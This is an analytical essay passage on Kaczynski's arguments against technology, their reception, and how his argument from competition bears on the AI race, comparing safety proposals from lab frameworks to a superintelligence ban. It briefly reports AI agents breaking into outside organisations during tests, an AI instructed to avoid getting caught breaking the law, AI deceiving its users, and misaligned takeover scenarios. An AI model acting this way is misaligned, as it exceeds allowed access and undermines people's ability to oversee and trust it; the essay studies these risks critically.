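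In his foreword to the book, Kaczynski cited Joy, along with the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner, to show that his fear of technological progress was not eccentric. He added that he knew of no conventionally published writer who had openly concluded that technological society must collapse, and he blamed this on timidity. A simpler explanation in Joy's case is that he thought people could give up some technologies and keep the rest.

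### How people received the essay

The essay attracted enormous attention. Kurzweil claimed in 2002 that people had written about ten thousand articles on it. Some of the attention went straight to the quotation. On 13 March 2000, Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, a post to a mailing list, described Joy as sympathising with Kaczynski's ideas "if not the methods". Four days later, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on the quotation although Joy's thesis lay elsewhere. That was fair, although Joy had made it easy for them by quoting Kaczynski at length near the top of the essay. The Register had doubts of its own. It thought his inspections impractical, and it wondered whether someone might eventually prove that a machine can never be more intelligent than its inventor.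 (Chess programs had been beating their programmers for years.)

Joy's reputation also influenced readers. Another mailing-list post, *Bill Joy on the threats of technology* (cisler, 2000), recommended the essay for Joy's credentials, not for any originality. Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun, wrote in a letter to Wired that Joy's record of predicting the future was perhaps a reason to think harder about the issues. Joy earned that record designing software and computer chips, so it is a better reason to read him than to believe him about plagues and nanotechnology. Much of Silicon Valley was indifferent to the essay, according to *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000).

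Woudhuysen (2000), in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, gave the most direct answer to the quoted passage. He wrote that humans had depended more and more on machines since ancient times, "and a good thing too". This is a real objection, because dependence alone does no harm. A city that cannot live without its water pumps is better off than one that has none. But the objection does not address the later stages of the drift Kaczynski described, when people can no longer turn the machines off. Woudhuysen's original article acknowledged that Joy was disgusted by Kaczynski's tactics, but his introduction to a repost years later called the quotation a "friendly reference to the Unabomber".

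Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's forecasts and had often defended them against sceptics, but he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. As he read them, Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology and Joy wanted to give up whole fields, which Kurzweil thought would deprive patients of new treatments and drive research underground, where less responsible people would continue it. He proposed a "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Nanotechnologists, for example, would agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment, or would design each replicator to get its instructions from a central server that could withhold them.

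Kurzweil also said that Kaczynski was right about how deeply the benefits and risks of technology are entangled. But if paragraph 121 were strictly true, Kurzweil's own proposal would fail too, since nobody could remove even one bad part. He needed the weaker claim that a whole field is too entangled to give up but a particular design within it is not. He cited computer viruses as evidence that such protections work, saying that they did damage worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. But defenders learn from each computer infection and repair their systems afterwards, whereas an engineered plague might kill millions before anybody had learned from it. Kurzweil replied that people would respond much more intensely to a lethal threat, which is probably true, but they might not respond in time.

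Others rejected relinquishment more thoroughly. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos as saying that people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether cars were a good thing, so they could hardly decide in advance which technologies to give up. That ignorance should also make them less confident that a new technology is safe. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a "frightening dystopia" if governments enforced it. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. Yet fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, so efforts to stop their spread had not failed completely.

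Technology optimists have since cited the essay as an example of pessimism that proved unfounded. Pethokoukis wrote *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* when the essay was circulating on social media again. He called it a favourite of conspiracy theorists, "right up there with" Kaczynski's manifesto. He observed that the nanomachines Joy feared were still science fiction and that gene editing looked more promising than scary, while AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate.

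Pethokoukis is right that Joy's nanotechnology forecast failed. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and it did not come. His date for intelligent robots, 2030, has not yet passed. Pethokoukis also suggests that Joy's alarm may have helped to keep the American government's nanotechnology programme away from assemblers. If it did, the absence of gray goo is poor evidence that the alarm was unnecessary. The failed forecast also does not count against the three paragraphs that Joy quoted, because Kaczynski did not mention nanotechnology in them.

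## Kaczynski's argument from competition and the AI race

Kaczynski kept writing in prison, and his later argument against technology is much closer to the case for AI risk than the manifesto is. In 1995 he mostly feared a technological system that worked well and kept people as pets. *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011) argues that no such system can last, because competition among its most powerful organisations will wreck the planet. Kaczynski had read Joy by then, and he agreed in a footnote that amateurs might one day release a tiny replicator that devastated the world, but he thought disaster nearly certain even if nobody made one.

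He reworked the essay into a chapter of his 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*. The argument does not rely on the power process. In the book's second edition, Kaczynski (2020) called most of his other arguments reasonably solid but admitted that he was going "out on a limb" in this chapter and that a rational person might disagree.

### Self-propagating systems and the forest kingdoms

Kaczynski defined a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing larger or more powerful or by giving rise to new systems with some of its traits. Examples include animals, beehives, companies, nations, political parties and schools of thought. Nobody inside such a system has to want it to spread. He then applied natural selection to these systems, arguing that those best suited to surviving and spreading tend to do so better than the others. He acknowledged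 that this is an obvious tautology. The rest of his argument depends on seven propositions that he found plausible but said he could not prove, and four of them matter most.

- Proposition 1: wherever there are enough resources, self-propagating systems will appear, and selection will give them ever more complex and subtle ways of surviving and spreading.
- Proposition 2: in the short term, selection favours systems that pursue their immediate advantage with little or no regard for long-term consequences.
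- Proposition 3: systems that live inside a larger system come to depend on it, and on the particular conditions within it.
- Proposition 7: once transport and communication are fast enough to cover the world, power ends up mostly with a small number of systems that operate worldwide.

To illustrate Proposition 2, Kaczynski imagined several small rival kingdoms in a forest. The kingdoms that clear the most land grow the most food, support the most people and so have the strongest armies. If one king spares his trees because he worries about the future, his neighbours conquer him. Soon only the reckless kingdoms remain, the forest disappears, and they all collapse. Even a king who foresees the disaster can do nothing useful about it alone, because sparing his trees would make him lose his kingdom sooner.

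Proposition 3 follows from the same reasoning. Kaczynski's example was the first vertebrates to live on land. Any that kept their gills in case they had to return to the water carried an organ they could not use, and they lost out to those without gills. This is why whales drown if they cannot surface. Organisations that hold resources in reserve for a breakdown are at a similar disadvantage. In paragraph 173 of the manifesto, people drift into dependence on machines because the machines make better decisions. Competition adds a reason missing from that paragraph, since a company that keeps trained engineers and manual controls so that it could switch its machines off spends money that its rivals save.

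Kaczynski concluded from these propositions that a few worldwide systems, using modern technology, will fight for power in the short term and push the climate, the oceans and the economy far outside the limits within which complex life evolved. He argued that everything is now so closely connected that a breakdown in one place will spread everywhere. He offered this as the reason astronomers have never detected radio signals from other civilisations, claiming that they all destroy themselves in the same way.

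Kaczynski has little evidence for such a large conclusion, and the kingdoms in his example are invented. In 2011 he wrote that something similar had probably happened to the ancient Maya, but in the book he conceded that competition was unlikely to be the only cause of the Maya collapse and that clean historical examples are hard to find. He also described the idea that Earth might end up a dead planet as his unproven opinion, though he still considered a devastated biosphere nearly certain.

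### Machines and superfluous people

The last part of the chapter, which also circulates separately as *The techies' wet-dreams* (Kaczynski, 2016), attacks Kurzweil and other optimists who expected technology to make them immortal. Kaczynski argued that the system would not keep them alive. In his view, governments and companies look after pensioners, disabled people and prisoners serving life sentences only because they still need most people's work, and that majority would bitterly resent a system that discarded people when they grew old. This reason would disappear once machines did all the work. People would then survive only if they were worth more relative to their upkeep than any machine, but people need food, schooling and sleep. Selection would therefore favour systems that eliminated them, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. Merging with machines would not save anyone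 for long, since competition would strip out compassion, love and anything else that did not help a system compete.

In the manifesto, an elite decides what happens to everyone else, but in Kaczynski's argument from competition, nobody decides and the elite is eliminated too. By 2016, he had also made the point about institutions needing people that Kulveit and colleagues made central to gradual disempowerment nine years later. His version is harsher, since he expected people to lose their lives as well as their influence.

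Kaczynski thought the process had begun, and cited newspaper reports of cuts to pensions and benefits in America and Europe. Many of these reports date from the years just after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments were short of money for reasons mostly unrelated to machines. He knew that American household incomes had since risen, but attributed this to the economic cycle.

Kaczynski wrote that machines would only have to be better than people at the technical decisions that keep organisations competitive. They would not need to match human intelligence in general, or be capable of tact, art or conversation. He had little doubt that people could eventually build machines with greater general intelligence than their own, but in a note he seriously doubted that the world's leading systems would ever need them. Without that need, he thought, they might never fund the research. His doubt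 now looks mistaken, since several of the world's richest companies are competing to build such machines. It also fits poorly with his own Proposition 2, which implies that if general intelligence gave any organisation an edge, its rivals would have to pursue it too, whatever they thought of the consequences.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies natural selection to the AI systems themselves. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems can easily meet all three, because companies will use many different systems, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works. Hendrycks expects this to produce selfish AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that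 spread it at the expense of humans, whether or not it has intentions.

Hendrycks describes a scenario, which he calls speculative, in which one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it generally does better and gives its owner an advantage. Both companies stop checking their systems' work because months have passed without a mistake and checking costs money. If the scenario is right, it is not enough for some developers to build safe AI, because others will build AI that outcompetes it.

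The weak point is the step from selection to selfishness. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, a process that meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, and the dogs became friendlier. Selection favoured what users wanted in Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove and some websites required it, yet users left for browsers that worked better. Hendrycks replies that a product can spread just as well by seeming useful as by being useful. That is more worrying for AI than for browsers, because an AI may be able to deceive the people who choose it.

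Alexander's widely read blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) makes a more general version of the argument. In what he calls a multipolar trap, competitors sacrifice something they value to get ahead. Since they all do it, they end up in the same relative positions but worse off. Alexander names the process after Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. Kaczynski's forest example describes the same process, but this doesn't show that Alexander borrowed from him, because the idea of a commons ruined by its users is much older than either of them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that his conclusion changes if they are only 95% selfish. That objection works better against Alexander than against Kaczynski, who could answer that the kingdoms of less selfish people are the ones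 that disappear.

Kaczynski's and Alexander's remedies are nearly opposite. Kaczynski wanted to take modern technology away from the competitors. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", an entity devoted to human values and powerful enough to stop the competition. Such an entity would be a far more powerful technology than any Kaczynski wanted to destroy.

### An illustration with two developers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two AI developers each start with a capability of 1. The first doubles its capability every year. The second spends part of its budget on safety and grows by 80% a year. After five years the first has 2⁵ = 32 and the second has 1.8⁵, or about 18.9, which is 37% of their combined capability. After ten years the second developer's share is 26%. It has grown enormously and made no mistakes, but its customers and investors will compare it with its rival.

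Now suppose both developers sign an agreement to spend the same amount on safety, and inspectors can enforce it. Each developer's capability grows by 80% a year and reaches 18.9 after five years, so each has half the total. Caution no longer puts either one behind, but both reach a capability of 32 about eleven months later than the reckless developer would have.

Kaczynski took for granted that recklessness gives a competitive advantage, but the example shows that this depends partly on whom accidents harm. If recklessness carries a 10% chance each year of an accident that ruins only the reckless developer, its average growth is no faster than the cautious developer's, because 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. At any higher risk, the cautious developer grows faster on average. But selection acts on survivors. About 59 out of a hundred reckless developers would get through five years without an accident, and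 each of them would be larger than every cautious developer. AI risk arguments are about accidents that ruin everybody, as losing the forest did, and caution gives no relative advantage in those cases.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this case for three AI companies, or labs. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Slowing down for a month reduces the danger by some amount, and a lab accepts the delay only if that amount exceeds a certain hurdle. Under a rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is *r*, the cost of waiting another month for the profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For each of *N* racing labs it is

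*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *π* is the share of the industry's expected value that goes to the winner, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. The first term is bigger than *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that it creates. The second is the reward for beating the others. With *N* = 3, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times as high as under the common rule.

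In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe on the way is 75%. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. These figures are not evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. The model is more useful for showing what the race depends on. If there were no prize for finishing first, the probability would fall to 12% even without an agreement. Adding a fourth lab would raise it to 81%.

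Falling behind is also much less harmful in Gan's race than in Kaczynski's. By Gan's formula, a lab that arrives a year after two tied rivals still has about a one-in-six chance of winning the prize, whereas Kaczynski's king loses his kingdom if he hesitates. How far Kaczynski's argument applies to AI depends heavily on which account is closer to the truth.

People seem to behave somewhat as the argument predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which offers some hope, because people who match an opponent's recklessness may also match an opponent's caution. But a laboratory game is weak evidence of how companies behave with billions of dollars at stake.

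### Three reasons why peace would not last

Kaczynski saw that an agreement, or a single victor, might end the competition. He doubted that anyone could reach and enforce such an agreement, since the leading powers had failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons or to limit carbon dioxide. He argued that even if they succeeded, the peace would be unstable for three reasons.

1. The world would still be so complex and closely connected that a local failure could spread everywhere.
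2. The groups that make up each great power hold together because they face an outside threat. Without one, they would turn on each other. He quoted Benjamin Franklin's remark that a party breaks into divisions as soon as it has got what it wanted.
3. New self-propagating systems would keep appearing and would evolve ways to escape notice or suppression, until some were strong enough to challenge the rulers. He mentioned drug cartels, terrorists and hackers, but thought that legal newcomers such as young corporations probably mattered more.

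His first reason is the least specific to agreements. Engineers limit the spread of failures by putting barriers between the parts of a system. Kaczynski argued in the book that doing this for the whole world would take an impossibly elaborate plan. Separate barriers in banks, power grids and data centres would still help, and people would have more time to build them if they were not racing each other.

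History gives some support to the other two reasons, though less than Kaczynski claimed. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ended Japan's civil wars around 1600, had no serious foreign enemy for more than two centuries, and for most of that time their lords did not fight each other. When timber ran short, the authorities restricted felling and encouraged planting, and the forests recovered. Jared Diamond describes this in *Collapse*, the book that Kaczynski cited for the Maya. The case is close to Kaczynski's forest example, except that Japan had a single ruler. However, American warships arrived in 1853, and in 1868 domains that had armed themselves with Western weapons overthrew the shogunate. So his second reason did not hold for a very long time, and then something like his third came true.

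Arms control has had similarly mixed results. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, so rivals can limit a weapon without abolishing it. But New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has lasted better, partly because manufacturers found substitutes and partly because it restricts trade with non-members, which reduces the advantage of not joining.

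The third reason seems the most serious for AI. In the example of two developers, suppose a third stays outside their agreement and keeps doubling every year. After five years it has 46% of the total and each of the others has 27%. Whether that could happen depends largely on whether anyone can build advanced AI unnoticed, which is easier to prevent while it takes large data centres than if a few ordinary computers were enough.

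In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Kaczynski. A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that it might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every challenger. It could end arms races and change which traits selection favors. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since an agency that newcomers could overthrow would not be a singleton. The rest is about whether surveillance will improve faster than ways of evading it, and neither writer had much evidence about that.

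Bostrom also saw a danger in a singleton, a world order with one agency in charge. If a state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it and its people can leave, but if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. Anyone who wants to escape a race this way has to worry about a few people using AI to seize power.

Kaczynski also considered the objection that people might organise the world as well as a mammal's body, whose cells do not compete destructively. He replied that selection needed millions of animals over millions of generations to produce such bodies, while there will never be more than a few hundred contenders for world power, and a handful of failures could destroy them all. This is a good reply, but it weakens his own argument. If selection among a few hundred contenders is too weak to make them cooperate, it may also be too weak to guarantee that they are reckless. He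 could say they became reckless earlier, when they were small and numerous, but then he would need evidence about how particular organisations behave.

He also argued that nobody could design a stable world, because nobody can rationally control how a society develops. John Jacobi, a former associate whom Kaczynski had renounced, accepted this argument and found the theory of self-propagating systems convincing. But in his review of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Jacobi pointed out that this argument contradicts the later chapters, where Kaczynski gives rules for planning a revolution. A revolutionary movement is also a complex system, and it depends on people who will follow the plan for years without changing it to suit themselves.

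### Restraint among AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which had presented itself as unusually cautious, gave up its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A king in Kaczynski's forest would reason in almost exactly the same way.

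The following summer, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal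 safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September. But OpenAI did not perish like the cautious kingdom. On 29 September Reuters relayed a report that it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*). A leading company can evidently stop for a few weeks and survive. This is a weak test of Proposition 2, because both companies paused after embarrassing failures, when carrying on might have driven away customers or brought in regulators. A stronger test would be a company that held back for a year when nothing had gone wrong.

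On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company committed to slowing down. The argument from competition would lead one to expect this, since a company loses little ground by accepting evaluators but might lose a lot by slowing down.

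The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, has the same gap. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not address speed. In his model it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. The audits might still reduce the danger if they make labs put more into safety, but Gan finds that the labs offset part of the benefit by also putting more into capability. When he raises the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%.

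It would not be enough for one lab to slow down, either. Gan finds that its rivals slow only partly, so the industry gets much less protection than if the same limit applied to every lab. He also finds that open publication could, in principle, replace a common rule. If every lab shared its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep secrets, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

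American rules cannot bind those rivals. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement sets no limits yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. It adds that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within one country but is difficult to extend beyond it. Still, the nuclear powers also began with talks and a hotline, and binding limits came years later.

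So far, Kaczynski has been right that the competitors would not accept binding limits on the race. But he thought they never would, and a few months of 2026 are too short a period to settle that.

### The charge of being a cult

Kaczynski called the optimists' beliefs "Technianity" and wrote that they had the marks of "an apocalyptic and millenarian cult". In his comparison, the Singularity, when technical progress becomes explosively fast, was their Judgment Day, utopia would follow, and the technologists were the elect who would live forever. He admitted that they had no uniform doctrine, but thought the same was true of the early Christians. Such cults tend to arise in times of great change or crisis, so he suspected that the believers were anxious about the future and had made up a myth to escape from it. Kurzweil had told another critic that he did not come to his views by looking for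 a new faith, and Kaczynski answered that St Paul had not been looking for one either.

Critics now say much the same about people who expect AI to bring catastrophe instead of paradise. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described concern about AI risk as a millenarian apocalypse cult. The two charges overlap in their targets. Kaczynski's list of organisations through which technologists hoped to guide progress included the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the best-known sources of the warning that superintelligence would kill everyone.

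The comparison with religion may help explain why some people find these beliefs attractive, but it cannot show that they are false. A forecast of sudden catastrophe followed by a new world resembles the Book of Revelation whether or not the forecast is well founded. Kaczynski's own forecast also fits this pattern, since in it the technological system collapses, a small group of revolutionaries foresees the collapse, and the survivors return to wild nature.

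## Ending industrial society versus restricting or securing AI

Kaczynski thought competitors would never restrain themselves, so he concluded that people must take modern technology away from all of them. AI safety advocates who share his worry about competition want to restrict one technology, or only make it safer, and keep the rest. Their approach depends mostly on people being able to remove a dangerous part of technology without losing the whole, which Kaczynski said was impossible.

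### A single goal

Kaczynski wrote that revolutionaries must have no goal except destroying the industrial system until they had wrecked it (200). If they also pursued social justice, he argued, they would need a central organisation to enforce it, fast transport and communications to run the organisation, and farms and factories to feed and clothe the poor. They would end up keeping most of the technology they had set out to destroy (201). He compared humanity to an alcoholic with a barrel of wine, who must not take even one small drink (203).

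This rule led him to some odd conclusions. He thought a green party that won control of Congress would set the cause back, because voters would blame it for the unemployment that followed (194). Although free trade agreements probably harmed the environment, he suggested that revolutionaries might favour them, because in a unified world economy a breakdown in one major country would bring down the others (196). He admitted that the attempt to destroy the system might leave dictators in control of it, but thought the risk worth taking (195).

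The worst consequence of ending industrial society would be loss of life, since the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology (167). Kaczynski thought it might not be cruel to work for a breakdown, because the system might well collapse anyway and a later collapse would be worse. He added that many people value freedom and dignity above a long life (168), and that the system's survival might cause as much suffering as its breakdown (169).

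The argument that a later collapse would be worse depends on how likely that collapse is, which Kaczynski never estimated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collapse now would kill 4 billion people and a collapse in fifty years would kill 6 billion. Hastening the collapse saves lives on average only if the later one is more than two-thirds likely. If the chance is one in ten, hastening it kills 3.4 billion more people on average than waiting. The argument about dignity might persuade someone to risk his own life, but it doesn't justify risking the lives of people who would rather live a long life.

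The manifesto's positive ideal was wild nature, meaning whatever on Earth functions independently of human management, including the parts of human nature that organised society does not regulate (183). Kaczynski said that without advanced technology most people would have to live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters, but he did not promise that this society would be better (184). People would still have tools, because he distinguished technology that a village can make and use without outside help from technology that depends on large organisations (208). After the Roman Empire fell, craftsmen kept building water wheels, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair. A refrigerator, like an aqueduct, depends on large organisations, because it needs factory-made parts, electricity and a suitable gas (209).

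### In what sense he was a primitivist

In *Letter to a Turkish Anarchist*, Kaczynski traced his rejection of civilisation to the age of eleven, when he read about Neanderthals and began to feel drawn to primitive life. But he did not think that life was easy, and in *The Truth About Primitive Life* (2008) he attacked the anarcho-primitivists, who want to abolish civilisation and tend to describe hunter-gatherers as leisured, equal and gentle.

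Anarcho-primitivists claimed that hunter-gatherers worked no more than four hours a day. Kaczynski replied that the best-known evidence, from Bushmen in southern Africa, counted only hunting and foraging. With food preparation, firewood collection and other necessary work included, the Bushmen worked more than forty hours a week. He calculated that the Siriono of Bolivia worked far more than sixty hours a week. He wrote from experience about cracking black walnuts and softening deerskins by hand. He also gave examples of hunter-gatherers who tormented animals for fun and of Australian and Tasmanian groups with powerful chiefs.

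Kaczynski still thought hunter-gatherers had better working lives than modern people. Their work was hard and often monotonous, but in his view it took skill, it fed people they knew, and no boss gave them orders. Allen writes in *The Woods* that much of the essay celebrates primitive life. It still came as an awkward surprise to John Zerzan and other anarcho-primitivists who had admired the manifesto, according to Expressive Egg's *The Truth About The Truth About Primitive Life*.

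Kaczynski was a primitivist in the sense that he ranked hunting and gathering above industrial life, but he did not believe in a lost paradise or insist that everybody hunt and gather. A village of peasants with a blacksmith and a water mill would have met the manifesto's requirements.

### From safeguards to a ban

The mildest proposals for dealing with dangerous AI come from the companies that build it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High level, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't limit how capable AI may become, as long as the safeguards remain adequate.

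Dario Amodei argues for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although he has not proposed that Anthropic stop. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

Others want to ban the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. By the institute's count, almost 65,000 people signed, including eight Nobel laureates and some AI company executives. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky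 and Nate Soares had argued for stopping development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), saying that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted such a ban in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training new models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The coalition would have to approve and monitor training runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded the higher limit, taking about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing AI for particular purposes, such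 as driving cars. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

| Position | Harm feared | What is to stop | End state wanted | Cost accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski | Loss of freedom and dignity, ruin of wild nature | All technology that depends on large organisations | Wild nature and small communities | Many deaths, loss of modern medicine and industry |
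| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or vast economic damage | Release or development of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Powerful AI in wide use | Delays, spending on safeguards |
| Amodei's essay | Capabilities advancing faster than safety | Uncoordinated racing | Powerful AI, reached more carefully | Later profits and benefits |
| PauseAI | Catastrophe, loss of democratic control | Training of the most powerful general systems, for now | Safe AI under democratic control | Delayed benefits |
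| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Harms ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction | Development of superintelligence, until people meet two conditions | Beneficial AI tools, perhaps superintelligence later | No superintelligence for an unknown time |
| Scher and colleagues | Chiefly extinction through misaligned takeover | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Existing and specialised AI, superintelligence once it is safe | Possibly decades of lost benefits, inspections, some risk of authoritarian abuse |

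Unlike the other proposals, Kaczynski's would take away things that people already need to stay alive. Billions of people depend on artificial fertiliser and electricity, but nobody yet depends on a superintelligence. A long ban on superintelligence could also lead to deaths, if the technology would have cured diseases that doctors cannot. But it would leave those patients no worse off than they are now, whereas de-industrialisation would kill people who are currently healthy. This difference will shrink if hospitals and food supplies come to rely on general AI systems, because removing those systems would then cause some of the harm that Kaczynski was willing to accept.

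### Hopes for a highly technological future

Many of the people who warn about AI are enthusiastic about technology. The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring. Bostrom has written hopefully about using technology to live much longer and richer lives. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence, and later decided that it would probably be fatal. He and Soares now suggest that people might use the time gained from a ban to increase human intelligence, which would turn people into the engineered products that Kaczynski feared.

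In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says he became so worried about AI that he considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking offline a book he had written on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Yet he hopes for "a loving plurality of posthumanities", with new kinds of minds, an end to ageing and sentient life throughout space, and he wants ordinary humans to be part of it. Kaczynski also expected technology to transform human beings beyond recognition within a few centuries (177), but he considered this one of the strongest reasons to destroy it.

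### Testing the claim that technology is inseparable

Others have shared Kaczynski's view that people cannot keep only the good parts of technology. Kevin Kelly, a technology enthusiast, quotes paragraph 121 of the manifesto on his website The Technium and accepts the observation while condemning the murders. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing and nuclear strategy, wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", in a passage that Nielsen quotes. He thought people would have to rely on patience, flexibility and intelligence to make a long series of small, correct decisions, and did not conclude that they should destroy technology.

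Kaczynski's example of medicine does not show that reform is hopeless. Medicine depends on chemistry, but not on uses of chemistry such as nerve gas. He would have had to show that the good parts of technology depend on the bad ones, or that people who have the good parts cannot stop themselves from using the bad.

He tried to show the latter with human genetic engineering. He predicted that no code of ethics could keep it to a minor role for long, because its power would be an irresistible temptation and most of its uses would seem obviously good (124). The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which dates from 2012, made this a practical question. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey of national policies found about 75 countries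 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that explicitly permitted it. In 2023, however, British and American regulators approved a sickle cell treatment that uses CRISPR to edit a patient's blood cells without changing the genes her children inherit. Governments have therefore allowed CRISPR as a treatment for patients while largely preventing its use on embryos meant for pregnancy.

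Kaczynski might reply that this is only a delay. In 2025 American start-ups were raising money to work on editing embryos, and some parents who use IVF already choose among embryos by genetic test. He wrote that any barrier would fail "sooner or later" (133), a claim that no number of years can refute. But he also wrote "Probably sooner", and only three edited children are publicly known after fourteen years of CRISPR, which is some evidence against that. He also said that only a ban on all genetic engineering of humans would truly protect freedom, and that no technological society would ever adopt one. None has so far, but few people would want a ban that also covered the sickle cell treatment.

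Kaczynski also argued that medical progress would force governments into eugenics even if nobody wanted it. If doctors cured diabetes, he wrote, genes for it would spread until the state had to genetically engineer people (122). Doctors have treated diabetes with insulin since 1922, and no government has yet needed to do this. Genes take many generations to spread, which leaves plenty of time to improve the treatment.

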